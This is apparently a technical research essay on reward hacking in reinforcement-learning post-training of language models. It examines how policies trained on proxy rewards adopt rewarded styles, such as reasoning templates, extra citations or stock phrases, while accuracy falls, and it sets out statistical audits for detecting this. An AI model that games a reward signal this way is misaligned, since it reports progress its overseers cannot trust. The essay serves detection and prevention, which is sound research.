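If a reward model scores only the phrasing, the optimal policy uses that phrasing in every response as β approaches zero. The formula only reweights responses that the reference model already writes, and 66 per cent of those with the phrasing were right, so accuracy rises from 50 to 66 per cent if the same proportions hold within each prompt. If the reward model also has the arithmetic check that is right 95 per cent of the time, accuracy reaches 96 per cent at β = 1.

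*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy trained on GSM8K with a structural reward that gave a bonus of 3 points for writing at least three lines of reasoning, whatever they contained. The obvious exploit was to pad responses with empty lines. But on 1,319 test problems, correct responses had more lines than incorrect ones (6.47 against 5.51 on average), and a larger share of their lines contained arithmetic (0.63 against 0.51). The bonus also stopped at three lines, and the average response had six, so there was little incentive to add more. The audit does not rule out subtler exploits.

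Run B in Countdown ended with 7 per cent of answers correct, far below where it started. Simple reweighting of this kind cannot produce that drop, so it must have another cause, and there are at least four candidates.

### Four routes to a fall in accuracy

The score may saturate. Once wrong responses in the right style score almost as high as correct ones, training only weakly favours the correct ones. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports on policies that had to explain a decision by citing the features responsible for it. Training on an exact reward raised true performance from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. When the reward was instead a proxy that measured only recall, and so did not penalise unnecessary citations, the proxy score reached 0.974 while true performance fell to 0.692. The policy had learned to cite more features, 7.4 per explanation instead of 6.1.

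But saturation alone predicts drift more than collapse. In the same paper, a policy rewarded only for outcomes received no learning signal in 137 of 150 steps, yet its true performance fell only to 0.714. The Countdown runs also lost much of their accuracy while the probe's mean score was still rising.

When right and wrong responses earn the same reward, training can favour the wrong ones if they are more common. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, the logit behind each response (the number that sets its probability) rises in proportion to its current probability times its advantage. If a wrong styled response is three times as common as a right one and both earn full reward, the wrong one's logit rises three times as fast. The optimum would have kept the ratio between them at three, but training can push it much higher on the way there. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives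 more general conditions under which updates favour hacked responses over correct ones that earn the same reward from a fixed verifier.

Correct answers may also be too rare in the policy's samples for it to learn from them. Even if training multiplies their probability by a large factor, that probability can remain negligible. Style is then the only part of the reward the policy can raise. This explanation fits the Skywork experiment in *Reward Under Attack*, where reward rose and accuracy stayed near zero throughout. It fits Countdown poorly, because training on the verifier's score raised the same supervised checkpoint's accuracy to 55 per cent. It also explains flat accuracy better than falling accuracy.

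A third possibility is that the rewarded style replaces the search for an answer. A model solving Countdown has to try combinations, and a response that goes straight from a stock opening to an equation has tried few. Sanyal and colleagues provide evidence that rewarding form can have this effect. They compared a reward that required reasoning before the answer with one that also accepted a bare answer. Under the looser reward, every policy they trained stopped writing its reasoning. On GSM8K, Qwen-2.5 7B scored 85.5 per cent under the looser reward and 92.4 under the strict one, while Gemma-3 12B scored 86.4 and 94.6. They call the accuracy results mixed, but accuracy was lower under the looser reward in 21 of their 24 comparisons.

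The parallel is incomplete because those policies dropped the reasoning altogether, whereas run B's policy kept the outward form of reasoning. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) reports a case closer to additive scoring. A search agent earned separate points for its behaviour and for correct answers, and its reward was still rising after 1,302 steps while its accuracy fell. If the behaviours that earn points compete with getting the answer right, a policy can increase its total reward by giving up some accuracy.

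Penalizing a surface feature can lower accuracy even on questions that need little search. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3B Llama model on a learned reward, with and without a length penalty. Without the penalty, accuracy stayed at its starting level. With the penalty, responses became shorter and more confident, and accuracy fell on open-ended trivia questions but not on a multiple-choice test. They attribute the drop to optimization pressure shifting from length to confident wording.

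Finally, the policy may produce text so unlike the training data that the proxy scores it wrongly. The additive model assumes that the proxy's errors stay as small as they were in training, but the exponential factor greatly amplifies any larger error. Suppose one response in a million is wrong but scores 3 points above all the others. At β = 0.1 its factor is exp(30), about 10 trillion, so it makes up nearly all of the optimal policy's output. A policy is unlikely to sample such a response at first, but it can approach it through a series of responses that each score slightly higher.

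The style's weight can change as well. Lamparth and colleagues measure a reward model's reliance on a feature by fitting the best linear approximation to its scores. The coefficients depend on the responses used for the fit, so a weight measured on an audit distribution may not hold on the policy-induced distribution. For example, a reward model that gives a style a weight of 1.33 among familiar responses may score text quite differently when every sentence follows the template.

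Misreading is the most plausible of the four explanations for Countdown. It can produce a large fall, and it fits the later degradation of the run that began with the probe's own kind of text. Displacement could have happened at the same time, and there are too few published rollouts to show how much each contributed.

### Style that causes correct answers

A 66/34 split can arise because the style helps produce correct answers, because correct answers lead to the style, or because something else causes both. A classifier given only the split assigns the style the same weight in all three cases, but the results of rewarding the style differ greatly between them.

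If the style helps, it is not a confound, and rewarding it is sensible. The best evidence that a style can help comes from *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025), which also used Countdown. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with identical reinforcement learning. Both models started with similar, low scores, but Qwen reached about 60 per cent and Llama about 30. From the start, Qwen had used four behaviours more often than Llama: checking results, backtracking from failed attempts, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target.

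To test whether these behaviours mattered, they first trained Llama on a small set of worked solutions that displayed them, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now matched Qwen, even when every solution in the set was wrong, provided that the solutions showed the behaviours. Two control sets, one with empty reasoning and one with placeholder text of matching length, left Llama at about 30 to 35 per cent, so longer responses alone did not help.

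They also trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text before the reinforcement learning. Llama matched Qwen when the text was rich in the four behaviours, but improved little when similar text contained few of them.

These are interventions, so they are much stronger evidence than a correlation. But they changed what the model did as well as what it wrote. A sentence such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" contains a calculation, and no control set included the language of checking without any checking. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing such comments and tried one combination after another until it found the answer. Evidently the search was what helped, and the wording was optional by then.

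The supervised model used in the Countdown probe experiment was trained on a dataset called "cog_behav_all_strategies". Judging by its name, this is probably the dataset in which Gandhi and colleagues combined all four behaviours, or a similar one. If so, much the same behaviours helped a policy when the reward was exact but became an empty template when the reward came from a probe.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a stranger case, in which a style seemed to raise accuracy although neither was rewarded. In *Spurious Rewards*, they report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 from rewards assigned at random, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. They attribute this to clipping in the GRPO algorithm, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability and, as a side effect, favours whatever the model already tends to write. Qwen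 tends to reason in code, and the share of responses that did so rose along with accuracy, from about 65 per cent before training to over 90 afterwards, according to the Interconnects post *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, by one of the co-authors.

The switch to code is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Even if the share of responses with code had risen 35 points to 100 per cent, this could have added 21 points of accuracy only if responses with code were correct more often than those without it by about 61 percentage points.

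Another explanation is contamination. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the same model the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6 per cent of the problems and answered 53.6 per cent correctly despite the missing text. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, Qwen completed none of the problems and answered 2 per cent correctly. Random rewards may therefore have helped it recall answers it had already seen.

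Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards produced steady gains on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and inverted rewards quickly damaged the model. The new problems test only calculation, while MATH-500 covers a wider range of skills, so these results do not prove that all of the original gain came from memorisation.

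The starting score is also in dispute. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers, including this one, underestimated their models' scores before training, which exaggerates the gains. Wu and colleagues likewise found that much of the apparent improvement only raised the model to the score it could already reach without its chat format.

Later work has not settled the question. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the effect to clipping and entropy, and argues that its training data do not overlap with Qwen's. But the model could still have memorised the test problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to layers in Qwen that retrieve memorised answers, but its tests treat any question that changed from wrong to right as leaked, which assumes part of the conclusion. The random-reward result is much weaker evidence that a style can cause correct answers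 than the Llama experiments are.

### Style that follows from correct answers or easy problems

A model may write a phrase such as "this works" after a successful check. Selecting finished responses that contain the phrase would then raise accuracy, because the check is more likely to have succeeded in those responses, but inserting the phrase into a wrong response would not correct it.

Reinforcement learning can act like either of these. The formula for the optimum treats every response as separately adjustable, which makes it a form of selection. But a neural network uses the same parameters to write "this works" in many contexts, so an update that makes the phrase more likely after a successful check can also make it more likely after a failed check or no check at all. This spread undoes the gain that selection would have brought, though it doesn't by itself push accuracy below its starting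 level.

Differences in problem difficulty can produce the same association. If a model tends to write numbered steps on easy problems and also tends to get those problems right, the steps predict correctness across the dataset, even though they may not help identify which of several answers to the same problem is correct. A classifier that cannot judge difficulty will still give them weight. The policy cannot choose easier problems, but it can number its steps on all of them. At β = 0.1, a weight of 1.33 would lead it to number the steps in nearly every response, with no gain in accuracy on any problem.

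## Measuring whether style and correctness have come apart

Decoupling is a change over training, so measuring it takes two sets of rollouts on the same prompts, one from before the policy trained on the proxy and one from after. For each rollout, the investigator records the prompt, the proxy's score, whether the answer is correct and how much of the style it contains. Checking correctness takes almost no effort with a verifier. Without one, people or a more reliable grader have to label a sample, and their mistakes affect every figure computed from it.

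### The gap between proxy score and accuracy

The quickest measure is the mean proxy score minus accuracy. This difference is meaningful only if the proxy outputs a probability. A Bradley-Terry reward has no natural zero, so one can only check whether it moves in the same direction as accuracy.

The two quantities must be in the same units, even when one of them is a probability. The training log for run B in Countdown ends with a gap of 0.990 − 0.166 = 0.82, but the 0.166 includes partial credit for wrong answers that parse. Using the evaluated accuracy of 0.073 instead gives a gap of 0.92. The starting gap matters too. Run A's logged gap ended smaller than run B's (0.67 against 0.82) but grew more, because it started at −0.12 and run B's started at +0.17.

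The gap between proxy and trusted scores can be large even while a policy is still improving. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a policy trained on medical questions with a rubric, a checklist of criteria for a good answer. Both scores rose until about step 240. The trusted score then peaked at 31.2 per cent and declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 per cent and the gap widened from 29 points to 44. Someone who saw only the 29-point gap might have stopped the run while the policy was still improving.

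A gap between the verifier's score and the true reward can also be harmless throughout training. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, one flawed verifier lacked a rule that affected the correct decision. By the end of two training runs, its scores were 0.31 and 0.38 below the true reward. But the true reward rose from 0.731 to 0.875 and 0.840, about as high as training with the exact reward achieved, because the flawed verifier still ranked most responses in the right order.

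The gap also doesn't show what caused an error. A proxy that overrates long answers can produce the same gap as one that overrates stock phrases.

### Correlation, conditional rates and the likelihood ratio

In Countdown, the correlation between template score and correctness was 0.320 at the outcome checkpoint and 0.025 at the end of run B. Yeung and Ramaswamy describe this as the template becoming fully decoupled from correctness.

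Their other figures use a cut-off of three or more markers, and they give the rate of such rollouts overall (0.151) and among wrong answers (0.125), but not among correct ones. It follows from the accuracy of 0.607:

rate among correct = (0.151 − 0.393 × 0.125) / 0.607 = 0.168

The likelihood ratio is the rate among correct answers divided by the rate among wrong ones, here 0.168 / 0.125 = 1.34. Seeing three markers therefore raised the odds that an answer was correct by about a third.

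For a style that is either present or absent, the correlation depends on these rates in a simple way:

correlation = (a − b) · √[p(1 − p) / (s(1 − s))]

where a is the rate of the style among correct answers, b the rate among wrong ones, p the accuracy and s the overall rate. With the Countdown figures it comes to 0.06.

| Measure | Outcome checkpoint | End of run B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.607 | 0.077 |
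| Rate of three or more markers, correct answers | 0.168 | 1.000 |
| Rate of three or more markers, wrong answers | 0.125 | 1.000 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.34 | 1.00 |
| Correlation, three-marker cut-off | 0.06 | undefined |
| Correlation, full count | 0.320 | 0.025 |

So the conclusion depends on the cut-off. A moderate association disappeared on the full count, but at a cut-off of three markers there was hardly any association to begin with.

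The two correlations are compatible if the marker count separates right answers from wrong ones at some point other than between two and three markers. Yeung and Ramaswamy do not publish the distribution of counts, but the following invented distribution reproduces their mean of 2.00, both rates and the correlation of 0.32.

| Number of markers | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 34.4% |
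| 2 | 80.5% | 53.1% |
| 3 | 16.8% | 12.5% |

With a cut-off at two markers instead of three, this distribution gives a correlation of 0.43. Most of the information is in the absence of the style, since answers with a single marker are nearly 13 times as common among wrong answers as among correct ones. A likelihood ratio for the presence of a style should therefore be reported with one for its absence.

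The cut-off for the number of markers has to be fixed before anyone looks at the rollouts, because an investigator who tries several can find one that supports either conclusion. Another option is a measure that needs no cut-off, such as AUROC. *CoRA* (2026) uses it to report how well surface features of the wording alone predict correctness. For one Qwen2.5 model trained with GRPO, the AUROC was 0.592 on the mathematics benchmark MathQA. On medical and science questions, it was between 0.5 and 0.6 for many of the models. Calculating it before and after training on a proxy would show whether wording had become less informative about correctness.

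Optimisation can make a style much more common even if the style is only weakly associated with correctness at the start. At the three-marker cut-off, a classifier with no other evidence would give the style a weight of 0.35 in log-odds, about a quarter of the weight in the earlier example of 100 sums. If the reward were that log-odds score and β were 0.1, optimisation would multiply the odds of the style by about 32, enough to raise a style from 15 per cent of rollouts to 85 per cent.

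### When the correlation shrinks for other reasons

The correlation depends on p and s as well as the two rates, so it can fall even when the relation between style and correctness has not changed. Statisticians call this range restriction, where a correlation shrinks because one of its variables hardly varies in the sample.

Low accuracy can reduce the correlation between phrasing and correctness without changing the likelihood ratio. In the example of 100 sums, the correlation was 0.32 at 50 per cent accuracy. If accuracy fell but the phrasing stayed as common as before among right answers and among wrong ones, the correlation would be 0.15 at 5 per cent accuracy and 0.07 at 1 per cent. The likelihood ratio would stay at 1.94.

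The fall in accuracy accounts for part of the drop in correlation in Countdown. At the outcome checkpoint, a correlation of 0.32 means that correct and wrong answers differed in template score by about 0.69 standard deviations. If that difference had persisted while accuracy fell to 0.077, the correlation would still have dropped to 0.18. The fall in accuracy doesn't explain the remaining drop, from 0.18 to 0.025. A narrower spread of template scores could explain some of it, but the published figures don't include the spread.

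At the other extreme, every rollout has the style. Then s = a = b = 1, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Most statistical software returns a missing value, and a script that converts missing values to zero will report that style and correctness are completely decoupled. The same thing would happen if the prompt had told the model to number its steps, even with no proxy involved.

For run B, the conditional rates are better evidence than the correlation, because low accuracy alone cannot raise the share of wrong answers that use the style from one in eight to all of them. A rate of 1.0 among both correct and wrong answers shows only that the style no longer distinguishes them. Testing whether the style became universal because the proxy rewarded it requires an intervention, such as rephrasing the responses and scoring them again.

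### The proxy's AUROC on the new rollouts

The style measures do not cover the proxy's own performance, which can be measured by recomputing its AUROC on rollouts from the trained policy. When answers are either right or wrong, the AUROC is one minus the chance that the proxy prefers the worse of two responses, which *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* calls selection error. Unlike the correlation, the AUROC does not shrink just because few answers are correct, although it becomes less precise.

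The most useful number missing from Yeung and Ramaswamy's analysis is the AUROC for the rollouts of either probe-trained policy. A mean score of 0.99 with 92 per cent of answers wrong is compatible with almost any AUROC. If the AUROC had dropped to 0.5, the probe's scores would no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. If correct answers still scored 0.995 and wrong ones 0.989, the AUROC would be 1.0, and the scores could still be used to pick the best of several responses, even though they would be useless as estimates of accuracy.

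AUROC doesn't measure the size of score differences, so a correct answer that outscores a wrong one by 0.006 counts as much as one that outscores it by 0.6. Comparing the mean proxy scores of correct and wrong answers shows the average gap.

There is good reason to expect the figure to change. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, notes that researchers measured almost all published verifier error rates on a fixed set of outputs. In one study that varied the outputs, a verifier without reference answers rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from weak models but only 17 per cent of those from strong models. That study did not involve reinforcement learning, and the survey treats it as a hypothesis that error rates change during training for verifiers with reference answers. It recommends measuring error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end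 of training.

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

The Countdown figures for the template all combine rollouts from different problems, so differences in difficulty could account for part of the 0.320. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard. On the easy prompts, 90 per cent of answers are correct and 80 per cent have the style, while on the hard prompts, 30 per cent are correct and 20 per cent have the style. Even if style and correctness are independent within each prompt, the correlation across all the answers is 0.37.

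The remedy is to compare answers to the same prompt. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, did this for the length of reasoning and the share of it spent on review. They generated 16 responses per question from each of ten models. They then subtracted the question's average from each response's style measure and from its correctness (1 or 0), and correlated what remained:

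within-prompt correlation = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages for the question a response belongs to and the sums run over all responses. They dropped questions that a model got always right or always wrong, since these contain no information about what separates the two. As a check, they fitted a regression with a separate baseline for each question, and its results agreed closely.

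Among responses to the same question, longer reasoning and more review were generally associated with lower accuracy, although for Claude 3.7 in mathematics, more review was associated with higher accuracy. Other stylistic features had no consistent relation to accuracy across models. A correlation measured on one model therefore doesn't reliably predict the correlation in another, and the same caution applies to two checkpoints of one policy that write very differently.

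The distinction between pooled and within-problem scores also matters for the proxy, because RLOO and GRPO compare rollouts of one prompt. A proxy that only reflects which problems are easy contributes nothing to training. For the outcome checkpoint, Yeung and Ramaswamy report a probe AUROC of 0.980 when pooled and an average of 0.927 within problems. The within-problem figure is closer to what the policy was trained on.

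Dropping uniform prompts skews the comparison between checkpoints when accuracy collapses. The 8,000 rollouts from the end of run B amount to 16 for each of 500 problems. At an accuracy of 0.077, at least 28 per cent of problems should have no correct answer, and more if difficulty varies. The remaining problems tend to be easier, whereas before training the filter also removes easy problems that the policy always solves. A fair comparison would use only problems with mixed results at both checkpoints, with their number reported.

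### Intervals that respect the grouping

Sixteen rollouts of one prompt carry less information than 16 rollouts of different prompts. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this for the errors of rule-based verifiers on about 25,000 groups of eight responses. The correlation between errors in the same group was 0.530. The standard adjustment divides the number of rollouts by a design effect:

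design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

where k is the group size and ρ the correlation within groups. For k = 8 it is 4.71, so eight responses are worth about 1.7 independent ones. Xin notes that shared difficulty may account for some of the clustering. That leaves the adjustment intact, because the interval has to allow for clustering whatever its source.

If Countdown's rollouts were clustered to the same degree, all 8,000 would carry as much information as about 900 independent ones. The standard error of the final correlation, 0.025, would then be about 0.033 instead of 0.011, and the correlation would be indistinguishable from zero. Because a correlation has its own design effect, the borrowed ρ only illustrates how much clustering could matter. The fall from 0.320 to 0.025 is far too large to be sampling error with either standard error.

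Smaller differences are less robust. Yeung and Ramaswamy found that a modified reward raised accuracy by 2.8 points. Treating all rollouts as independent gave p < 0.001, while using one rollout per problem gave p ≈ 0.18. Using one rollout per problem is safe but discards fifteen-sixteenths of the data.

A cluster bootstrap uses all the rollouts. It draws 500 prompts at random with replacement, keeps every rollout of each prompt drawn, recomputes the measure, and repeats this many times. The middle 95 per cent of the results is the confidence interval. For an interval on the change between two checkpoints, each draw should use the same prompts for both. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) also tests a hierarchical version, which resamples the texts within each group as well and gives more conservative intervals. For averages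 such as accuracy, the clustered standard errors in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) are a quicker alternative.

These methods become unreliable when only a few prompts have any correct answers. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against intervals based on the normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points, and finds that clustered standard errors do not fix the problem. In that situation, reporting the number of correct rollouts and the number of prompts they came from is less misleading than reporting a narrow interval.

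### Which figures to report together

For both checkpoints, a usable report gives the accuracy, the mean proxy score among correct and among wrong answers, how often the style appears in each group, and the proxy's AUROC within prompts. Each figure needs an interval computed over prompts. The likelihood ratio can be calculated from the two style rates. The correlation is a reasonable supplement if it uses the full count and is reported with that count's spread.

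"Correct" also needs one definition throughout. The outcome checkpoint's last answers were right 60.7 per cent of the time, which matches the 0.607 in the template table, but its first answers were right 58.3 per cent of the time in the same evaluation.

Intervals over prompts do not cover differences between training runs, which only repeated runs with different seeds can measure.

### An audit that did not find padding

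The GSM8K audit in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* compared correct and wrong answers from the policy trained with a bonus for three lines of reasoning. Correct answers averaged 6.47 lines, 63 per cent of which contained arithmetic, while wrong answers averaged 5.51 lines, 51 per cent of which did. The 10th and 90th percentiles of the line count were three and ten. The paper argues that padding would have made the two groups similar or put the wrong answers ahead.

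The figures rule out some simple exploits, namely writing the minimum and stopping, and padding mainly the wrong answers. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 4.1 lines of arithmetic and 2.4 other lines in a correct answer, and 2.8 and 2.7 in a wrong one, so correct answers were longer because they contained more arithmetic. The reward's code discards blank lines before counting, so padding would have required filler text.

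But the argument fails if the policy pads every response equally. If it had learned to add two lines of filler to each one, both averages would have risen by two and the difference would still be 0.96. Detecting this requires line counts from a policy trained without the bonus, which the audit does not report. The comparison also pools all problems and counts any output without a readable answer as wrong. If some of those outputs were malformed or cut short, they would have lowered the average for wrong answers.

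The accuracy figures are more reassuring than the line counts. The policy trained with the bonus answered 64.9 per cent of problems correctly, compared with 43.8 per cent for the policy trained without it, though some of the gain may have come from answers being easier to parse. Both policies were also rewarded for correct answers throughout training, so we can infer little from this result about training in which a learned proxy is the only reward.

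## Checking the training data before fitting a reward model

A stylistic confound starts as a pattern in the training data, so a developer can look for it there before fitting the reward model. This requires only the labelled responses and some simple text processing. The developer lists style features, tests how well those features alone predict the labels, counts the examples that go against the pattern, and then repeats the comparison among answers to the same prompt.

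### Listing cheap features

The list should cover every feature that a short script can measure without judging the content. Examples include length in words and lines, the number of headings, bullet points and bold passages, and the use of stock phrases such as "let me", "step by step" and "this works".

The check should also cover which model wrote each response. Many datasets mix the output of several models. If the most accurate model always opens with the same sentence, that sentence will predict correctness across the dataset. A reward model receives no label for the source, but it can learn to recognise the source's stylistic patterns.

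For preference pairs, it is useful to measure the difference between the two responses. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites an analysis by Moya and colleagues of direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. They traced a policy's reliance on a spurious feature to the feature's average bias and its correlation with the feature that should decide the choice. A developer can estimate the bias from any labelled pairs, but estimating the correlation requires an independent measure of quality, such as a verifier.

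### The style-only baseline

The next step is to fit a classifier to these features alone. Logistic regression is a sensible start because its weights are easy to interpret, and decision trees can pick up thresholds that it misses. All responses to a prompt need to be on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise the classifier can gain accuracy by recognising the prompt, for instance if all the answers to it are unusually long or short.

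The classifier's result needs to be compared with chance and with the result of a full reward model on the same held-out prompts. Refitting the classifier on shuffled labels shows how far above 0.5 its AUROC can get by luck. For the second comparison, a small, disposable reward model is enough, so the check can still come before fitting the main one. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, fitted a reward model with 3 billion parameters for this purpose and found that 8-billion-parameter models did about as well.

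Across seven preference datasets, reward models reached an average AUROC of 0.766. A logistic regression on a few interpretable features reached 0.672, about two-thirds of the reward models' advantage over chance. Some of those features were stylistic, such as Markdown formatting, which raised a response's win rate by 19 points with length held constant in data from the chatbot-comparison site LMArena. Others were substantive, such as whether the response refused the request, so 0.672 overstates how well style alone predicts preferences. The analysis also excluded mathematics and coding questions, where the figure might be quite different.

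If a classifier that uses only style performs almost as well as the full reward model, the reward model may have learned little else. A large gap doesn't rule out reliance on style, because better evidence about correctness doesn't reduce the weight that a classifier gives to style. In Countdown, the template score alone would have reached an AUROC of roughly 0.69 if its values were close to normally distributed. That is far below the probe's AUROC, but the gap would not have ruled out that the probe used the template.

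### A style-only accuracy of 65 per cent

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) runs this kind of baseline on its own benchmark. Each pair contains two answers to a user's question. The chosen answer meets needs the user has expressed, and the rejected one is written to avoid them. The same language model wrote both, so the label cannot be inferred from which model wrote an answer.

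One logistic regression used the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "but", and another used five measures of style: token count, sentence count, average sentence length, punctuation density and variety of vocabulary. Each user contributed one question, so holding out a fifth of the users also held out their prompts.

| Accuracy (%) | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
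| Function words | 65.0 | 64.5 | 61.4 |
| Five style measures | 62.4 | 63.3 | 64.9 |
| Best reward model tested | 72.4 | 75.9 | 75.5 |
| Same model, given the user's needs | 97.8 | 99.1 | 98.6 |

No style classifier passed 65 per cent, and Ma and colleagues conclude that style alone cannot reliably separate the answers. That is fair, but on the arts questions the classifier using function words beat chance (50 per cent) by two-thirds as much as the best reward model did. Nine of the 17 off-the-shelf reward models scored below 65.0 per cent on those questions. The comparison somewhat favours the style classifiers, because they were trained on pairs from this benchmark and the reward models were not. The right comparison would be a full reward model trained on the same pairs, which the paper does not include.

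The figures may also be on different scales. The reward models chose between two answers, but the paper does not say whether the style classifiers did the same or labelled answers one at a time. If they labelled single answers, 65 per cent accuracy would correspond to about 71 per cent on pairs, assuming normally distributed scores with equal spread, and would nearly match the best reward model on arts. The test set is also small, since a fifth of the arts questions is about 153 pairs, which gives a margin of error of five to eight points.

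Ma and colleagues had a language model reword every answer while keeping its meaning, and the accuracy of six off-the-shelf reward models changed by at most 2.1 points. These models evidently did not depend much on the exact wording. However, none of them had been trained on these pairs, so the test doesn't show what a reward model trained on them would learn.

A figure of 65 per cent is therefore acceptable in a benchmark that tests existing reward models, if the result of the rewording test agrees with it. In training data, the same figure means that a reward model can lower its loss by using function words, and the developer should find out which ones.

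### Counting the two rare combinations

Only correct answers without the style and wrong answers with it can separate style from correctness, so the developer needs to know how many there are. Counting them takes one table per feature. The counts also give a rough standard error for the weight that a logistic regression would put on the style:

standard error ≈ √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

where a, b, c and d are the numbers of examples in the four combinations. The smallest counts dominate. With 20 examples of each rare combination among many thousands of others, the standard error is about 0.32, and with 200 of each it is 0.10.

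The informative preference pairs are those where only one response has the style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) counted these in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data, which developers have used to train many open reward models. When only one response used list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5 per cent of the time, compared with 54.4 per cent for technical jargon. If the style were the only feature, its Bradley-Terry weight would be the log-odds of being chosen, 0.64 for lists and 0.18 for jargon.

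A developer who finds too few wrong rollouts with many markers, or too few correct ones with few markers, can collect more or rebalance the data. But adequate counts do not show that the data are safe. Among the 8,000 rollouts from Countdown's outcome checkpoint, about 390 were wrong and had three or more markers, and about 4,000 were correct and had fewer than three. Neither combination was scarce, yet run B ended with at least three markers in every rollout.

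### Repeating the check within prompts

Differences in prompt difficulty can distort all of these figures, just as they distort comparisons between checkpoints. Suppose a dataset has 500 answers to easy prompts and 500 to hard ones. On easy prompts, 90 per cent of answers are correct and 80 per cent have the style. On hard prompts, 20 per cent are correct and 30 per cent have the style. Within each group, style and correctness are independent.

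| | Correct, with style | Correct, without | Wrong, with style | Wrong, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 360 | 90 | 40 | 10 |
| Hard | 30 | 70 | 120 | 280 |
| All | 390 | 160 | 160 | 290 |

In the combined data, however, 71 per cent of answers with the style are correct and only 36 per cent of those without it. The correlation is

(0.39 − 0.55 × 0.55) / (0.55 × 0.45) = 0.35

where 0.39 is the share of answers that are both correct and in the style, and 0.55 is the overall rate of each.

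How much a reward model trained on these correct/incorrect labels relies on the style depends on how well it can predict difficulty from the prompt. If it predicts difficulty perfectly, its best output is 0.9 for every answer to an easy prompt and 0.2 for every answer to a hard one, with no weight on the style. If it cannot predict difficulty at all, its best output is 0.71 for answers with the style and 0.36 for answers without it, a difference of 1.49 in log-odds. Most reward models will fall somewhere between, and even fairly accurate predictions leave weight on the style. The ideal weight is still between 1.0 and 1.4 when the predictions are right 80 per cent of the time, and between 0.4 and 0.7 when they are right 95 per cent of the time. Fitting a classifier to the prompt alone gives a rough estimate of how well difficulty can be predicted from it.

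Preference pairs avoid this particular problem if each pair contains a correct and a wrong answer to the same prompt. Both answers then share the prompt's difficulty, and in the example above the style would be equally common among chosen and rejected answers.

The developer can run the check within prompts by pairing each correct answer with the wrong answers to the same prompt and refitting the style-only classifier to the differences between their features. Prompts with only correct or only wrong answers drop out, so the developer should report how many remain. The within-prompt check is useful even when the pooled association is near zero. For example, if models number their steps mainly on hard problems, numbered steps can show almost no association with correctness in the pooled data but still predict it among answers to the same problem.

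The same applies to the source model. If the outputs of an accurate model and an inaccurate one tend to have different features, those features will predict correctness in the combined data even if they don't predict it within either model's output.

### Finding unlisted features with UNMASK

A list written by hand contains only what its author thought of. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automate this step in *UNMASK*. They developed the method on text classifiers, mainly ones that decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither.

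UNMASK first gives a language model batches of examples without their labels and asks for surface patterns that recur in them. Each pattern, such as two sentences sharing more than two words, must come with a line of Python that returns true or false for any text. A different language model checks that the code matches the description. On 5,000 sentence pairs, this produced 625 candidate patterns, and removing duplicates and faulty code left 172.

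The statistical stage checks all the examples for each pattern and compares the odds of a label when the pattern is present and when it is absent. A pattern must have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and pass a significance test, corrected for the number of patterns tried, then pass again on the 30 per cent of examples held back. Further filters remove patterns that appear in nearly every example with a given label or predict the label poorly. The ten best remaining patterns go to the next stage.

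A strong association does not prove that a trained model uses the pattern. UNMASK uses a language model to rewrite examples without the pattern while preserving the correct label, then measures how much the classifier's probability for the associated label drops. The average drop must be at least three percentage points and statistically significant. In a human audit of 100 rewrites, 94 preserved the label.

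Nine of the ten patterns passed for a classifier built on the language model BERT, and six passed for one built on RoBERTa, so the two models had learned different shortcuts from the same data. Removing shared words lowered the predicted probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points. This drop is an upper limit on what any single pattern contributes, because a rewrite often removed several patterns at once. A full run cost $9.54 in language model fees.

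The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, failed the rewriting test for both classifiers. Ravuru and Srivastava cite this as evidence that a strong association need not lead to exploitation, but the test used only 27 rewritten examples, so it had little chance of detecting an effect. The average fall of 7.4 points was close to the 7.9 for a pattern that passed with 421 examples. The film review results are better evidence. Words such as "terrible" and "superb" predicted the label with average odds ratios near 5, but none of the 13 patterns tested had a significant effect when the reviews were rewritten to remove it.

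Before a reward model exists, a developer can run only the proposal and statistical stages, because the rewriting test needs a fitted model.

### UNMASK on RewardBench 2

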